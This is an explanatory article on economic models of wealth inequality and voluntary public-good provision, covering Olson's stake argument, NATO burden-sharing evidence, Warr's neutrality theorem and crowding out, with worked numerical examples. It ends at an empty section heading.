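# How wealth inequality affects voluntary contributions to public goods: the theoretical models

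## What do these models describe, and what do they mean by inequality?

In economics, a public good is something that everyone in a group benefits from, whether or not they helped pay for it. Examples are street lighting and the upkeep of a village's shared irrigation canal. When no government pays for a public good, the people who want it have to pay for it themselves, and each decides how much to give. Since the 1960s, economists have built mathematical models to work out whether differences in wealth among these people help or hurt the group.

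Theorists disagree about how inequality affects the provision of public goods. Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that inequality helps, since a group member with enough to gain will pay for the good alone. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, showed that a small redistribution of wealth among people who all contribute doesn't change the amount of the good provided. In later models, inequality can help, hurt, or do first one and then the other.

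Field evidence is also mixed. According to CORE Econ's textbook unit *Public good games and cooperation*, less unequal villages in south India maintained their irrigation systems better. Bardhan, Ghatak and Karaivanov (2007), in *Wealth inequality and collective action*, cite a study of 132 community-maintained projects in northern Pakistan that found a negative effect of inequality, but they also cite Robert Wade's work on south Indian irrigation, in which village elites played much the role Olson described. Such correlations are hard to interpret because, as Baland and Platteau (2001) point out in *Economics of Common Property Management Regimes*, users partly choose the size and make-up of their groups based on local conditions, so equality among members may result from whatever makes cooperation easy.

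Some of the disagreement in this literature is about definitions. "Inequality" has at least four meanings, and whether a group is better off is decided in at least three ways.

### A canal and four farmers

CORE Econ's example has four farmers who share an irrigation project. Each can pay $10 towards it or pay nothing, and every $10 paid raises the crop on each of the four farms by $8. A payment therefore costs the payer $10 and brings the village $32, of which the payer sees $8. Kim, one of the four, faces these payoffs in dollars:

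| Other farmers who pay | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim pays | −2 | 6 | 14 | 22 |
| Kim does not pay | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 |

Kim is $2 better off keeping her money, whatever the others do. A player's *best response* is the choice that leaves her best off given what the others have chosen, and Kim's is always to pay nothing. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player is making a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The only Nash equilibrium here is for nobody to pay, and everybody then earns zero, although each farmer would have earned $22 if all four had paid.

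Economists call it *free riding* when someone enjoys the good and lets others pay for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, the free rider problem is slightly broader than free riding because it also includes cases where nobody pays and there is no good to enjoy. The same incentive operates in both cases, and it kept the canal from being maintained.

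Real people often do better than this. CORE Econ cites experiments in which a fifth or more of the players cooperate in a one-off, two-person game of the same type, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented many communities that look after shared resources with rules, norms and punishments. The models mostly leave these things out and assume that each player decides alone and cares only about their own payoff. Baland and Platteau give a good reason to study that case anyway. People compare any agreement on offer with what they would get without one, and nobody will willingly join a scheme that leaves them worse off.

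In most of the models, players also choose how much to give, instead of facing Kim's yes-or-no decision. Each player *i* has an endowment *w<sub>i</sub>*, the wealth or income they can divide between private use and the public good. They give *g<sub>i</sub>* and keep *x<sub>i</sub>* = *w<sub>i</sub>* − *g<sub>i</sub>*. In the simplest version, the provision of the public good, *G*, is the sum of all the gifts.

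Once amounts can vary, it matters how a person's demand for the public good changes with her wealth. A *normal good* is one that she wants more of as she gets richer. In *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) define the public good as normal if the level of *G* she would choose rises with the sum of her own wealth and everyone else's gifts. Canal upkeep is probably normal in this sense, but a shared village tap might not be if households lay their own pipes as soon as they can afford to. Baland and Platteau warn that without normality there may be more than one equilibrium, and then the question of how a redistribution changes the outcome is no longer clear.

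Suppose a farmer has $30 and her neighbours have put $60 into the canal, so that her means in this wider sense are $90. Suppose also that she would most like to have $45 for herself and a $45 canal. She can't have that, because she can't take out $15 of what her neighbours put in. The closest she can get is to give nothing and keep her $30. This is a *corner solution*, an equilibrium choice at the limit of what the rules allow. Much of what follows about inequality depends on who is at a corner.

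### Giving and holding back

Bardhan and colleagues use irrigation as their leading example because it involves both clearing silt from a canal, which helps the other farmers, and taking water out, which leaves them less. Taking water involves a different class of good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* sets out the usual classification, in which a public good in the strict sense is non-excludable (nobody can keep others from using it) and non-rivalrous (one person's use takes nothing from anyone else's). A commons, such as a fishery or a pasture, is also hard to keep people out of, but its users compete because a fish that one person catches is no longer available to the others.

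Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan (1996), in *Inequality and Conservation on the Local Commons*, nevertheless treat restraint in using a commons as "analytically equivalent to contributing to a public good". Suppose two fishers own boats of the same size, and one of them leaves 10 fish in the water this season. The fish breed and become 16, which the two boats split equally next season. The fisher who held back has given up 10 fish to get 8, while the other gets 8 without giving up any. This is Kim's problem with fish instead of dollars, and the equilibrium is the same. Both fish now, although 16 fish later would have been better than 10 today.

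So forgone catch can stand in for a gift, and the surviving fish stock for *G*. But the effect of inequality can differ between the two cases, because people do too little work on a shared canal and too much fishing on a commons. The group loses if someone is too poor to help clear the canal as much as they would like, but it may gain if someone is too poor to buy another boat for an overfished bay. Baland and Platteau show that a transfer which leaves a poorer fisher unable to afford as many boats can reduce total effort and make the use of the fishery more efficient.

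Bardhan and colleagues cover both public goods and commons in one model. The shared input that a player receives is *b* times the player's own action plus *c* times the sum of everyone's actions. When *b* is zero and *c* is positive, only the total matters and everyone benefits from it, as with a pure public good. When *b* is positive and *c* is negative, each player gains from their own action but the total harms everyone, as in a commons.

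### Four kinds of inequality

The most familiar kind is inequality of endowments, where one farmer has more money than another to divide between the canal and everything else. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian studied this kind of inequality.

A second kind of inequality is in players' stakes. A player's *stake* (Olson called it "interest") is the share of the public good's benefit that goes to that player. Baland and Platteau measure it by ownership. In a fishery, a fisher's stake is their share of all the boats, and on a canal, a farmer's stake is their share of the irrigated land. If Kim owned 60% of the land, and the $32 of extra crop from each payment were divided in proportion to land, she would get $19.20 instead of $8. People with larger endowments often have larger stakes, but not always. A farmer may own most of the land but have little cash.

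*Capacity* is the most that a player can contribute to a shared resource or take from it. In Baland and Platteau's examples, a fisher can spare only the young fish that turn up in his own nets, and a farmer can usually build erosion barriers only on his own fields, since working on a neighbour's would need a contract that is hard to enforce. Capacity to take might be the number of boats a person can buy or get a loan for. In some models, wealth matters only through capacity. If players maximise profit, a richer one has no reason to fish more than a poorer one unless the poorer one has hit a limit.

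The last kind is inequality of costs or productivity, where the same effort costs one player more than another, or achieves less. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan describe a study of the Texas shrimp fishery in which crews differed in skill. The only practical agreement was a uniform quota. The best fishers would have lost the most under it, so they might well oppose it even though the fleet as a whole would gain.

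Wealth in a model can represent both capacity and stake. In Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan's fishery, a fisher's wealth determines how much he can catch this season (his capacity) and what share of the stock he will get next season (his stake). In Bardhan and colleagues' model, wealth is something like land, which a player cannot convert into canal upkeep but which makes the water worth more to him. Because "wealth" means different things in different models, two papers can reach opposite results about "wealth inequality" without contradicting each other.

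To study the effect of greater inequality, one has to change the distribution of wealth while holding the total fixed. Economists call such a change a *mean-preserving spread* when it makes the distribution more unequal. For two people, Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan define it as any change that widens the gap between them but keeps their total wealth the same, such as a change from 60 and 60 to 80 and 40, or from 80 and 40 to 100 and 20. In a larger group, no single gap describes the whole distribution, and the basic step is a transfer from a poorer person to a richer one.

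Some researchers have modelled inequality as a spread in the cost of inputs rather than in wealth, reasoning that poorer people pay more to borrow. Baland and Platteau object that the two approaches can give quite different answers. In their example, a poor user who borrows from a moneylender loses some wealth to a richer user who borrows from a bank. The poor user still pays the moneylender's rate, while the richer user has more collateral and gets a cheaper loan, so total harvesting rises. But if the richer user could already borrow as much as she liked from the bank and the poorer one only just qualified, the same transfer leaves her borrowing cost unchanged and raises his. Only one user's cost changes in each case, whereas a mean-preserving spread in costs raises one person's and lowers the other's by the same amount.

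### Three yardsticks

The simplest measure of success is provision, the amount of the public good that the contributions produce. Olson's argument is mainly about provision. Another measure is *joint surplus*, the sum of all players' benefits minus the sum of their costs. The strictest test is whether a change is a *Pareto improvement*, which makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

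The three measures can give different results in the example of Kim's canal. If only Kim pays, provision rises from nothing to $10, and joint surplus rises by $22, which is the $32 of extra crops less her $10. But Kim loses $2, so this is not a Pareto improvement. If all four pay, all three measures improve, and joint surplus reaches $88. Suppose instead that the canal is nearly clear and another $10 would add only $2 to each farm's crop. Paying it would still raise provision but would lower joint surplus, since the village would spend $10 to get $8.

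Redistribution can also increase contributions to a public good without increasing total output. Bardhan and colleagues consider moving land from poorer farmers, who do not contribute to the canal, to richer ones who do. The canal gets more upkeep, but extra land adds less and less to the crop of a farmer who already has a lot of it. The village therefore loses some output from moving the land and gains some from the better water supply, so total output could rise or fall. It is even harder for a transfer from poor to rich to be a Pareto improvement, because the people who gave up land or money have to get back at least as much through the better canal.

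### Two people with 120 between them

One small example can carry many of the results. Two people, A and B, have total wealth of 120. Each decides how much of their own wealth to give to a public good and keeps the rest, and every unit that either of them gives adds one unit to *G*. Each person has the utility function

*U* = ln(*x*) + ln(*G*)

where *x* is that person's own private consumption and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns: going from 10 to 20 adds as much utility as going from 20 to 40. Adding together two functions with diminishing returns also makes private consumption and the public good both normal, as the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods* point out for a very similar two-person model.

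Since ln(*x*) + ln(*G*) equals ln(*x* × *G*), each person prefers whichever outcome gives them the larger product of *x* and *G*. Suppose A and B have 60 each and both give 10. Each keeps 50, *G* is 20, and the product is 1,000 for both. If A gives one unit more, A's product rises to 49 × 21 = 1,029. A gains, so the starting point was not a Nash equilibrium. B, who still gives 10, gains more, with a product of 50 × 21 = 1,050.

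Only endowments can differ in this example. Both people enjoy the whole of *G*, giving costs them the same, and only their own wealth limits how much they can give. A mean-preserving spread is a new division of the 120, such as 70 and 50 or 100 and 20. Provision and the Pareto test apply directly. Joint surplus is harder to apply because utilities are not dollars, and adding A's to B's makes sense only if we count a unit of utility the same whoever has it.

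A game like this could have four kinds of equilibrium: both people give, only A gives, only B gives, or nobody gives. The logarithm rules out the last, because ln(*G*) falls without limit as *G* approaches zero and either person would give something to avoid that. The split of the 120 between A and B determines which of the other three occurs.

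## Why did Olson think inequality helps a group?

The people in Olson's argument differ in what they stand to gain, whereas A and B, with their 120 of wealth, differ only in what they own. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he imagines property owners lobbying for a cut in property tax. An owner of large estates saves more from a given cut than someone with a cottage, so each owner's stake is their share of the group's property. If the estate owner's saving exceeds the cost of the campaign, she gains by paying for it alone, and the cottage owners get their tax cut for free.

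Olson was mainly interested in the size of groups. He disagreed with many social theorists of his time, who assumed that people with a common interest would organise to pursue it, whatever their number. In a large group of equals, he argued, each member's share of the benefit is too small to be worth acting on. Inequality helps because it can give one member a large share even when the group is big.

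### The largest stake decides

Call player *i*'s stake *s<sub>i</sub>*, with all the stakes adding up to one, and let *B*(*G*) be the benefit to the whole group, in dollars, when provision is *G*. Player *i* chooses a gift *g<sub>i</sub>* to maximise

*s<sub>i</sub>* × *B*(*G*) − *g<sub>i</sub>*

The cost is linear, meaning each dollar given reduces the giver's satisfaction by one dollar's worth, however much she has already given. The model also assumes nobody runs out of money.

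The group's benefit from one more dollar of provision, *B*′(*G*), is assumed to fall as *G* rises. A player paying alone keeps giving until *s<sub>i</sub>* × *B*′(*G*) = 1, when another dollar would return her only a dollar. A player with half the stake therefore stops when one more dollar would bring the group $2, while a player with a tenth stops much earlier, when it would still bring the group $10.

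Once the player with the largest stake has given as much as she wants to, another dollar given is worth less than a dollar to everyone else, so they give nothing. In equilibrium she pays for everything, and provision is the *G* at which *s*<sub>max</sub> × *B*′(*G*) = 1, where *s*<sub>max</sub> is the largest stake. Olson points out that even though the stakes add up to one, the members' separate purchases don't add up to the right amount for the group, because whatever one member buys goes to all the others too and leaves them wanting less.

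Suppose *B* = 20√*G*. Then *B*′ = 10/√*G*, and the equilibrium condition gives *G* = 100 × *s*<sub>max</sub>². For a group of ten, in dollars:

| Largest stake | Provision | Group benefit | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth (all equal) | 1 | 20 | 19 |
| One half | 25 | 100 | 75 |
| All of it (a single owner) | 100 | 200 | 100 |

Joint surplus is highest at a provision of 100, where the last dollar given adds a dollar to the group's benefit. Only the single owner gives that much, because the whole benefit goes to that owner. When the largest stake is one half, the group does much better than ten members with equal stakes, but it still provides only a quarter of the best amount.

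The number of members affects how much the group provides only by changing the largest member's stake. Two equal members would provide 25, and so would a thousand members if one of them had half the total stake.

Olson also thought inequality could determine whether a group gets any of the good. The first unit is often expensive, for instance because someone has to set up an organisation. Suppose the set-up cost is $4. Before that cost, a member with stake *s* who pays for the good alone gains 100 × *s*², which is $1 for one of ten equals and $25 for someone with half the total stake. None of the equals would pay $4 to gain $1, so they get nothing, although they could have had a joint surplus of $96. The member with half the stake would pay, as would anyone with a stake above one fifth. Olson's general rule is that a member will provide the good if her stake is larger than the total cost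 divided by the group's total benefit.

### Who pays and who gains

Suppose again that there is no set-up cost, and that the estate owner has half the stake and nine cottagers have one eighteenth each. The estate owner pays all $25 and gets $50 of benefit, so she is $25 better off. The cottagers pay nothing and get $5.56 each, or $50 in total. She bears the whole cost for half the benefit, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. In a footnote he regretted the word's moral overtones, since he meant only that costs and benefits were out of proportion.

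The estate owner still does better than a member of an equal group. If ten equals split their $1 of spending evenly, each is $1.90 better off. Moving from there to the unequal group takes away almost half of each cottager's stake, but each cottager's gain rises to $5.56 because there is so much more of the good. Since the owner and the cottagers all gain, this move is a Pareto improvement. Moving on to a single owner raises joint surplus to $100 but isn't a Pareto improvement, because the cottagers are left with nothing.

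Olson doubted that the estate owner could credibly threaten to stop paying unless the cottagers contributed. If she gave nothing, the most any cottager would buy is 31 cents' worth. Her gain would drop from $25 to $5.56, while each cottager would lose only about $5.

Olson's condition for reaching the best amount is that members split the cost of each additional unit in the same proportions as they share the benefit. The estate owner would pay 50 cents of every dollar and each cottager about 5.6 cents. All of them would then want a provision of 100. The estate owner's gain would double to $50. Each cottager would get $11.11 of benefit for a payment of $5.56, which is the same gain they already get by paying nothing, so in this example the cottagers have no reason to agree to the split. If the estate owner's share of the benefit were above one half, the cottagers would lose by agreeing.

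### Three versions of the claim

People who cite Olson for the view that inequality helps a group may mean that the member with the largest stake gives the most, that provision rises with the largest stake, or that provision rises with any increase in inequality. The first two claims hold in the linear model, where the member with the largest stake is the only contributor. The third does not, because inequality can increase without affecting provision.

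Suppose one of the nine cottagers buys most of the land belonging to the other eight. The estate owner still has 50%, the new landowner has 40%, and the rest have 1.25% each. This is a mean-preserving spread, but provision stays at 25 and joint surplus at 75. The new landowner would have bought 16 if no one else had bought any, but she buys none because she already gets the estate owner's 25 for free.

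A mean-preserving spread can't lower the largest stake, so it can't reduce provision in this model. But when two different groups are compared, the more unequal one can provide less. Suppose that in another village two owners have 40% each and eight have 2.5% each. Its Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality on which zero means perfect equality, is 0.6, compared with 0.4 in the village with one estate owner and nine equal cottagers. Yet it provides only 16, compared with 25 in the village with the estate owner.

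Bardhan and colleagues cite studies from India and Mexico in which farmers cooperated less on irrigation where the Gini coefficient for land was higher. Those results count against the idea that inequality always helps a group, but they don't show the effect of increasing the largest stake in the group.

Olson compared an unequal group with an "otherwise identical" group of equals. The model supports him on that comparison, because any move away from perfect equality raises the largest stake. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan examined a broader reading of Olson, that more inequality always leads to a better outcome, and built a model of a fishery in which this is false. They accept that the larger player often has more interest in acting, but deny that a more unequal group will therefore act more successfully.

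The prediction that one member pays for everything is less secure, because it depends on the linear cost. Olson credits the economist Richard Zeckhauser with pointing this out. A member who has already paid a lot has less left for other things and becomes more reluctant to pay the next dollar. Those who got the good for free are in effect richer and may want to buy more of it. These income effects usually keep the largest member from paying the whole cost.

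### Do large allies pay more than their share?

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied the argument to military alliances and included income effects. Defence against a common enemy is close to a public good for the allies. Once NATO is defending Germany and France, for example, protecting Belgium costs almost nothing extra.

Olson and Zeckhauser imagine two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, with the same income per person but twice as many people in Big Atlantis. Suppose that Big Atlantis also spends twice as much on defence, so that each country spends the same share of its income. Both countries enjoy the same total defence, but another unit is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis and costs either country the same, so they can't both be content with their spending. Big Atlantis will want to spend more, or Little Atlantis less, and Big Atlantis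 ends up paying a larger share of its income.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested this with 1964 data on 14 NATO members. They ranked the countries by gross national product (GNP) and by the percentage of GNP spent on defence. The correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the orders match exactly and around 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.49. This was statistically significant at the 5% level. A different dataset for 1960 gave a correlation of 0.635. Differences in income per person didn't explain the pattern.

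The test is about who pays, so it can't show whether an alliance with one dominant member is better defended than an alliance of equals, which is the part of Olson's argument that favours inequality.

The figures also fit the version with income effects much better than the linear one. The United States had about 60% of the 14 countries' combined GNP and accounted for about 71% of their defence spending, which is far from all of it. Even Luxembourg spent 1.7% of its GNP on defence.

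With only 14 countries, a single one can change the result a lot. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but devoted 7.7% of its GNP to defence, a larger percentage than any ally except the United States. Removing Portugal raises the 1964 correlation to about 0.73, while removing the United States lowers it to about 0.36, which is no longer statistically significant.

Olson and Zeckhauser explained Portugal's case by pointing out that it was using its forces against an independence movement in Angola, so much of the benefit was purely national. They argued that such private benefits reduce the free-rider problem, and even that allies who distrust one another may keep larger armies than allies in perfect harmony. They also expected the pattern to disappear in an all-out war, when a country may want so much defence that it doesn't cut back as its allies do more. Britain, for example, kept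 up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American forces grew.

NATO's shared depots and pipelines provide stronger evidence. Members paid for these by agreed percentages, so each ally bore part of the cost of every addition, much as in Olson's cost-sharing rule. Here the correlation between national income and the percentage of income paid was −0.538. Smaller allies tended to pay a larger share of their income, which suggests that the payment rule matters and that large countries aren't simply more generous. But the facilities were all in continental Europe, brought in foreign currency, and eventually became the property of their host countries. Many of those countries were small, so they had their own reasons to pay.

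Results outside NATO were weaker or more mixed. Among 97 members of the United Nations in 1961, the correlation between GNP and how fully a country met its assessed contribution was 0.404. The correlation between GNP and foreign aid as a percentage of national income was 0.770 in one dataset. In another, which covered only 12 donors, it was 0.439 and not statistically significant.

There was little sign of the NATO pattern after 1967, although it reappeared after 2002. *Free-riding in alliances* estimates how each of the smaller NATO allies responded to growth in American and Soviet military spending between 1956 and 1988. The vast majority were free riders, and the larger ones among them free rode just as much as the smallest. This is evidence against the idea that burdens rise steadily with size. It fits the linear model better, because everybody below the top free rides in that model,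 but the model wrongly predicts that they spend nothing.

Evidence from other alliances is less favourable to Olson. In *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances* (2021), Joshua Alley looked at 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and found little evidence that members with a small share of the alliance's GDP free ride. One possible reason is that allies bargain over contributions, which the model leaves out. Another is that the security an alliance provides is only partly a public good. Barbara Elias found support for the second explanation in 144 requests that the United States made to local allies in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. These allies free rode about 45% of the time, and how likely they were to do so depended on whether the United States could exclude them from the benefits.

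## Why can redistribution leave a public good unchanged?

In Olson's linear model, provision depends on how the stakes are distributed, but when people have equal stakes and differ only in wealth, the distribution of wealth may not matter. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, proved that taking income from one contributor and giving it to another leaves provision unchanged, as long as nobody loses more than they were giving. Economists had assumed that such a transfer would change provision, because some people give away more of an extra dollar than others do.

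Warr was thinking of countries whose governments are bad at raising taxes and so can't easily pay for public goods. If redistribution changed how much people gave, other policies that shift incomes might increase provision indirectly. His result rules this out for transfers among people who already give. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian extended the result, now usually called the neutrality theorem, in *On the private provision of public goods*.

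### Choosing the total

Suppose again that A and B have 60 each, and that B gives 10. If A gives nothing, she keeps 60 and *G* is 10. If she gives 15, she keeps 45 and *G* is 25. Whatever she gives, her private consumption and the public good add up to 70. She is in the same position as someone with 70 to divide between the two, except that she can't choose a *G* below B's 10.

For any number of players, write *G<sub>−i</sub>* for the total that everyone except player *i* gives. Player *i* then chooses *x<sub>i</sub>* and *G* to maximise *U<sub>i</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*, *G*), subject to

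*x<sub>i</sub>* + *G* = *w<sub>i</sub>* + *G<sub>−i</sub>* and *G* ≥ *G<sub>−i</sub>*

This step makes the model tractable because each contributor in effect chooses the total contribution and needs to know only the others' combined contribution. The right-hand side of the equation is the resources available to her.

With the utility function in the example, each person wants the largest product of *x* and *G*. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so A splits her means of 70 into 35 and 35, which requires a gift of 25. In general, A wants a *G* of (*w<sub>A</sub>* + *g<sub>B</sub>*)/2, and B has already supplied *g<sub>B</sub>* of it. Her best response is therefore

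*g<sub>A</sub>* = (*w<sub>A</sub>* − *g<sub>B</sub>*)/2

or zero if that is negative. B's best response has the same form. When both have 60, the only pair of gifts that satisfies both equations is 20 and 20. Provision is 40, each keeps 40, and the product is 1,600 for both.

Both would be better off if each gave 30. They would then have a public good of 60 and keep 30 each, for a product of 1,800. They give too little in equilibrium because each considers only their own benefit. The most a person would pay for one more unit of the public good is *x*/*G*, which is 1 for each of them when *x<sub>A</sub>*, *x<sub>B</sub>* and *G* all equal 40. Together they would pay 2 for a unit that costs 1. Provision is efficient when the sum of these amounts equals the cost, or (*x<sub>A</sub>* + *x<sub>B</sub>*)/*G* = 1. With total wealth of 120, this happens when *G* is 60, however A and B divide the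 other 60.

### Why there is only one equilibrium

*Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) explains that Bergstrom, Blume and Varian used Brouwer's fixed point theorem to prove that an equilibrium exists. The proof takes a list of everyone's gifts and replaces each gift with that person's best response to the others, which produces a new list. Small changes in the first list cause only small changes in the second, and nobody can give less than zero or more than they own. Under those conditions, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that at least one list stays the same after the replacement, and that list is a Nash equilibrium.

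Ley (1996), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods: A Diagrammatic Exposition*, plots two people's best responses to each other's gifts and shows that the curves must cross. If B gives one more unit, A's means rise by one unit. When the private and public goods are both normal, she wants to use part of that unit for each, so she cuts her own gift by less than one unit (half a unit in the running example). Since each person offsets only part of the other's change, the curves cross only once. If people wanted less of the public good as they became richer, the curves could cross several times, and Ley draws a case with three equilibria.

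In 1986, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian published a proof that the Nash equilibrium is unique in larger groups. Two other economists told them that the proof was incorrect, although the theorem was right. In *Uniqueness of Nash equilibrium in private provision of public goods* (1992), they called the old proof "unduly opaque rather than wrong" and published a clearer one.

The example illustrates why two equilibria cannot have different levels of provision. In any equilibrium, a contributor keeps an amount equal to *G*, and nobody keeps more than *G*, since anyone who did would gain by giving a little more. Suppose both people give in one equilibrium, where provision is 40, and provision is 30 in another. Both keep 40 in the first and at most 30 in the second, so each must give at least 10 more in the second. That is impossible, because provision is the sum of the gifts and is lower in the second.

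The same contradiction arises with other tastes, as long as a person who wants a smaller *G* also wants less private consumption. This holds if both goods are normal, because a contributor who wants a smaller *G* must then have fewer resources, and so also wants to consume less.

### Moving 10 from B to A

Now suppose A has 70 and B has 50. If each took the other's gift of 20 as fixed, A would give half of her extra 10 and B would cut his gift by half of his loss, making the gifts 25 and 15. But B's gift is now 5 smaller, so A wants to give another 2.5, and A's gift is 5 larger, so B wants to give another 2.5 less. Each further adjustment is half the size of the one before. The sum 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … approaches 10, so A ends up giving 30 and B 10.

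| Wealth of A and B | Gifts | Provision | Each keeps | A's means | B's means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 20 and 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 + 20 = 80 | 60 + 20 = 80 |
| 70 and 50 | 30 and 10 | 40 | 40 | 70 + 10 = 80 | 50 + 30 = 80 |
| 80 and 40 | 40 and 0 | 40 | 40 | 80 + 0 = 80 | 40 + 40 = 80 |

The last two columns show why the public good is unchanged. A's wealth rises by 10 but B's gift falls by 10, so their sum is the same as before, and A chooses the same private consumption and the same total public good. B's wealth falls by 10 but A's gift rises by 10, so B's choice is also unchanged.

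To prove this for any group of contributors, let player *i*'s wealth change by *d<sub>i</sub>*, which is negative for anyone who loses. It is a pure redistribution, so all the changes add up to zero. If everyone except *i* changes their gift by exactly the change in their wealth, their gifts change by −*d<sub>i</sub>* in total. Player *i*'s means are then

(*w<sub>i</sub>* + *d<sub>i</sub>*) + (*G<sub>−i</sub>* − *d<sub>i</sub>*) = *w<sub>i</sub>* + *G<sub>−i</sub>*

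which is what they were before the transfer.

The lowest *G* that the player can choose does change. For someone who loses wealth, it rises because the others now give more. This removes some options, but her old choice is still available if her loss is no larger than her original gift, and it is still the best one. Someone who gains wealth gets new options, all with a smaller *G* than the others used to provide, but she won't prefer any of them. With diminishing returns, if a much smaller *G* were better for her than her old choice, a slightly smaller one would be better too. She could have had a slightly smaller *G* before the transfer by reducing her gift, and she chose not to.

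After the transfer, everyone still wants the same private consumption *x<sub>i</sub>* and the same total public good *G* as before, and each person can get them by changing their gift by exactly *d<sub>i</sub>*, the change in their wealth. The old outcome is therefore still an equilibrium, and it is the only one if both goods are normal.

### People with different tastes

Warr's own proof is shorter and makes it easier to see why differences in generosity don't matter. Each contributor gives until another unit of the public good is worth as much to her as the private consumption she would give up for it. This condition determines how much she keeps at each level of *G*. In the running example, everyone keeps an amount equal to *G*. Together, A and B keep 120 − *G*, so 120 − *G* = 2*G* and *G* is 40. The calculation uses only their total wealth, not how much each has.

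The argument also holds when A and B have different rules. Suppose B cares twice as much about private consumption as A does, so his utility is 2ln(*x*) + ln(*G*). B then keeps 2*G* for himself, while A still keeps *G*. Together they keep 3*G*, so 120 − *G* = 3*G* and provision is 30. If A starts with 50 and B with 70, A gives 20 and B gives 10.

Suppose a transfer moves 10 from A to B. In the new equilibrium A gives 10 and B gives 20, so provision is still 30, and A still keeps 30 and B 60. Economists before Warr had reasoned as if each person's gift were chosen with the other's held fixed. On that assumption, A would cut her gift by 5 and B would add only 3.33, so provision would fall. Warr also allowed for many private goods. Nobody's consumption of these goods changes, so the transfer doesn't affect prices either.

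Voluntary contributors with the same preferences end up with the same private consumption and the same utility, however unequal their wealth. Faias and colleagues credit Itaya, de Meza and Myles with showing this. In the last row of the table, A owns twice as much as B but is no better off.

Contributors also don't care which of them receives extra income. If A receives another 3, total income is 123, so provision is 41 and each person keeps 41. Private consumption rises by 1 for both A and B, and the result is the same if B receives the 3 instead.

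### How large a transfer can be

Moving from 60 and 60 to 80 and 40 takes 20 from B, which is all he used to give. He now gives nothing and has exactly the 40 he wants to keep. If he lost another 10, he would have to take 10 out of the public good to restore the old outcome, which he can't do, so provision changes from that point on. By symmetry, the outcome is the same for every division of the 120 in which the poorer person has at least 40.

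Warr's condition is that everyone affected by the transfer contributed beforehand and that nobody loses more than their original contribution. Faias and colleagues use a slightly stricter version, in which everyone must lose less than their contribution, so that the same people keep contributing. The case of 80 and 40 is still neutral, although it meets only Warr's condition.

The range of neutral transfers shrinks quickly as the group grows, so the theorem covers much less inequality in a large group than between two people. If *n* people with the same tastes as A and B have 60 each, each gives 60/(*n* + 1). That is 20 in a group of two, 6 in a group of nine, and 0.6 in a group of 99. In the group of 99, taking 1 from a single person breaks the theorem's condition, because that person loses more than they gave.

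### Taxes that replace gifts

Public spending can also leave provision unchanged. Suppose the government taxes A and B 10 each and spends the 20 on the public good. Each has 50 left. If both cut their gifts from 20 to 10, they still keep 40 each, and provision is 10 + 10 + 20 = 40. The tax has replaced gifts one for one, which economists call *crowding out*. *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?* (Andreoni and Bergstrom, 1996) credits this result to a 1982 paper by Warr.

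The proof is the same as for transfers, with the government as an additional giver. Let player *i* pay a tax of *t<sub>i</sub>*, and let *T* be the total that the government collects and spends on the good. If the others reduce their gifts by what they pay in tax, player *i*'s means are

(*w<sub>i</sub>* − *t<sub>i</sub>*) + (*G<sub>−i</sub>* − (*T* − *t<sub>i</sub>*)) + *T* = *w<sub>i</sub>* + *G<sub>−i</sub>*

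Again, nothing changes however the government divides the tax, as long as nobody pays more than they were giving. If A alone paid the 20, she would stop giving, B would carry on giving 20, and provision would still be 40.

Andreoni and Bergstrom show that even a subsidy for giving can have no effect. Suppose the government taxes A and B 10 each, refunds half of every gift, and spends whatever is left on the public good. Each still gives 20 and gets back 10, which covers the tax, so the government has nothing left to spend. If A gives one more unit, the refund halves her cost but also leaves the government with half a unit less for the public good, so she still pays one unit for each unit she adds to it. Andreoni and Bergstrom also find that a higher subsidy always increases provision if each person's tax is a fixed share of the total cost of the refunds instead of a fixed amount.

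Governments can still increase the public good by taxing people more than they would have given. A tax of 30 each on A and B pays for a public good of 60, which is the efficient amount. Both have 30 left and give nothing more, and both are better off than without the tax. Andreoni and Bergstrom argue that this limit on crowding out matters in practice, because voluntary gifts in a large economy fall far short of the efficient amount. Any government that wants to get near that amount will have to collect much more than people were giving.

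### What the proof takes for granted

Both results rely on one person's gift being a perfect substitute for another's. This requires everyone to pay the same price for a unit of the public good. If B had to spend 2 to provide a unit that A could provide for 1, moving 10 from him to her would remove 5 units of his giving and could add 10 of hers, so the changes would not cancel out. Perfect substitution also requires everyone to benefit from the total, no matter who gave it. Allouch studied networks in which people benefit only from what their direct neighbours provide, and found that neutrality has limited scope there.

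Players must also choose at the same time, taking the others' gifts as given. Warr's proof covers a single public good. He noted that the result doesn't extend directly to several goods that the same people pay for, although it still holds if the government provides all but one of them.

The most doubtful assumption is about motives. In the model, A cares about her gift only because it adds to *G*, so she is just as happy if B or the tax office provides the same amount. Bernheim (1986), in *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods*, extended this reasoning to show that even a tax on earnings, which would normally discourage work, can leave everything unchanged. He called such implications "untenable" and concluded that economists should look again at why people give. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, also found the predictions implausible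 and traced them to the same assumption. Someone who enjoys giving won't treat a neighbour's gift or her own tax bill as a full replacement for her gift, so her gift no longer changes by exactly the amount of the transfer.

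## Who contributes when wealth is unequal?

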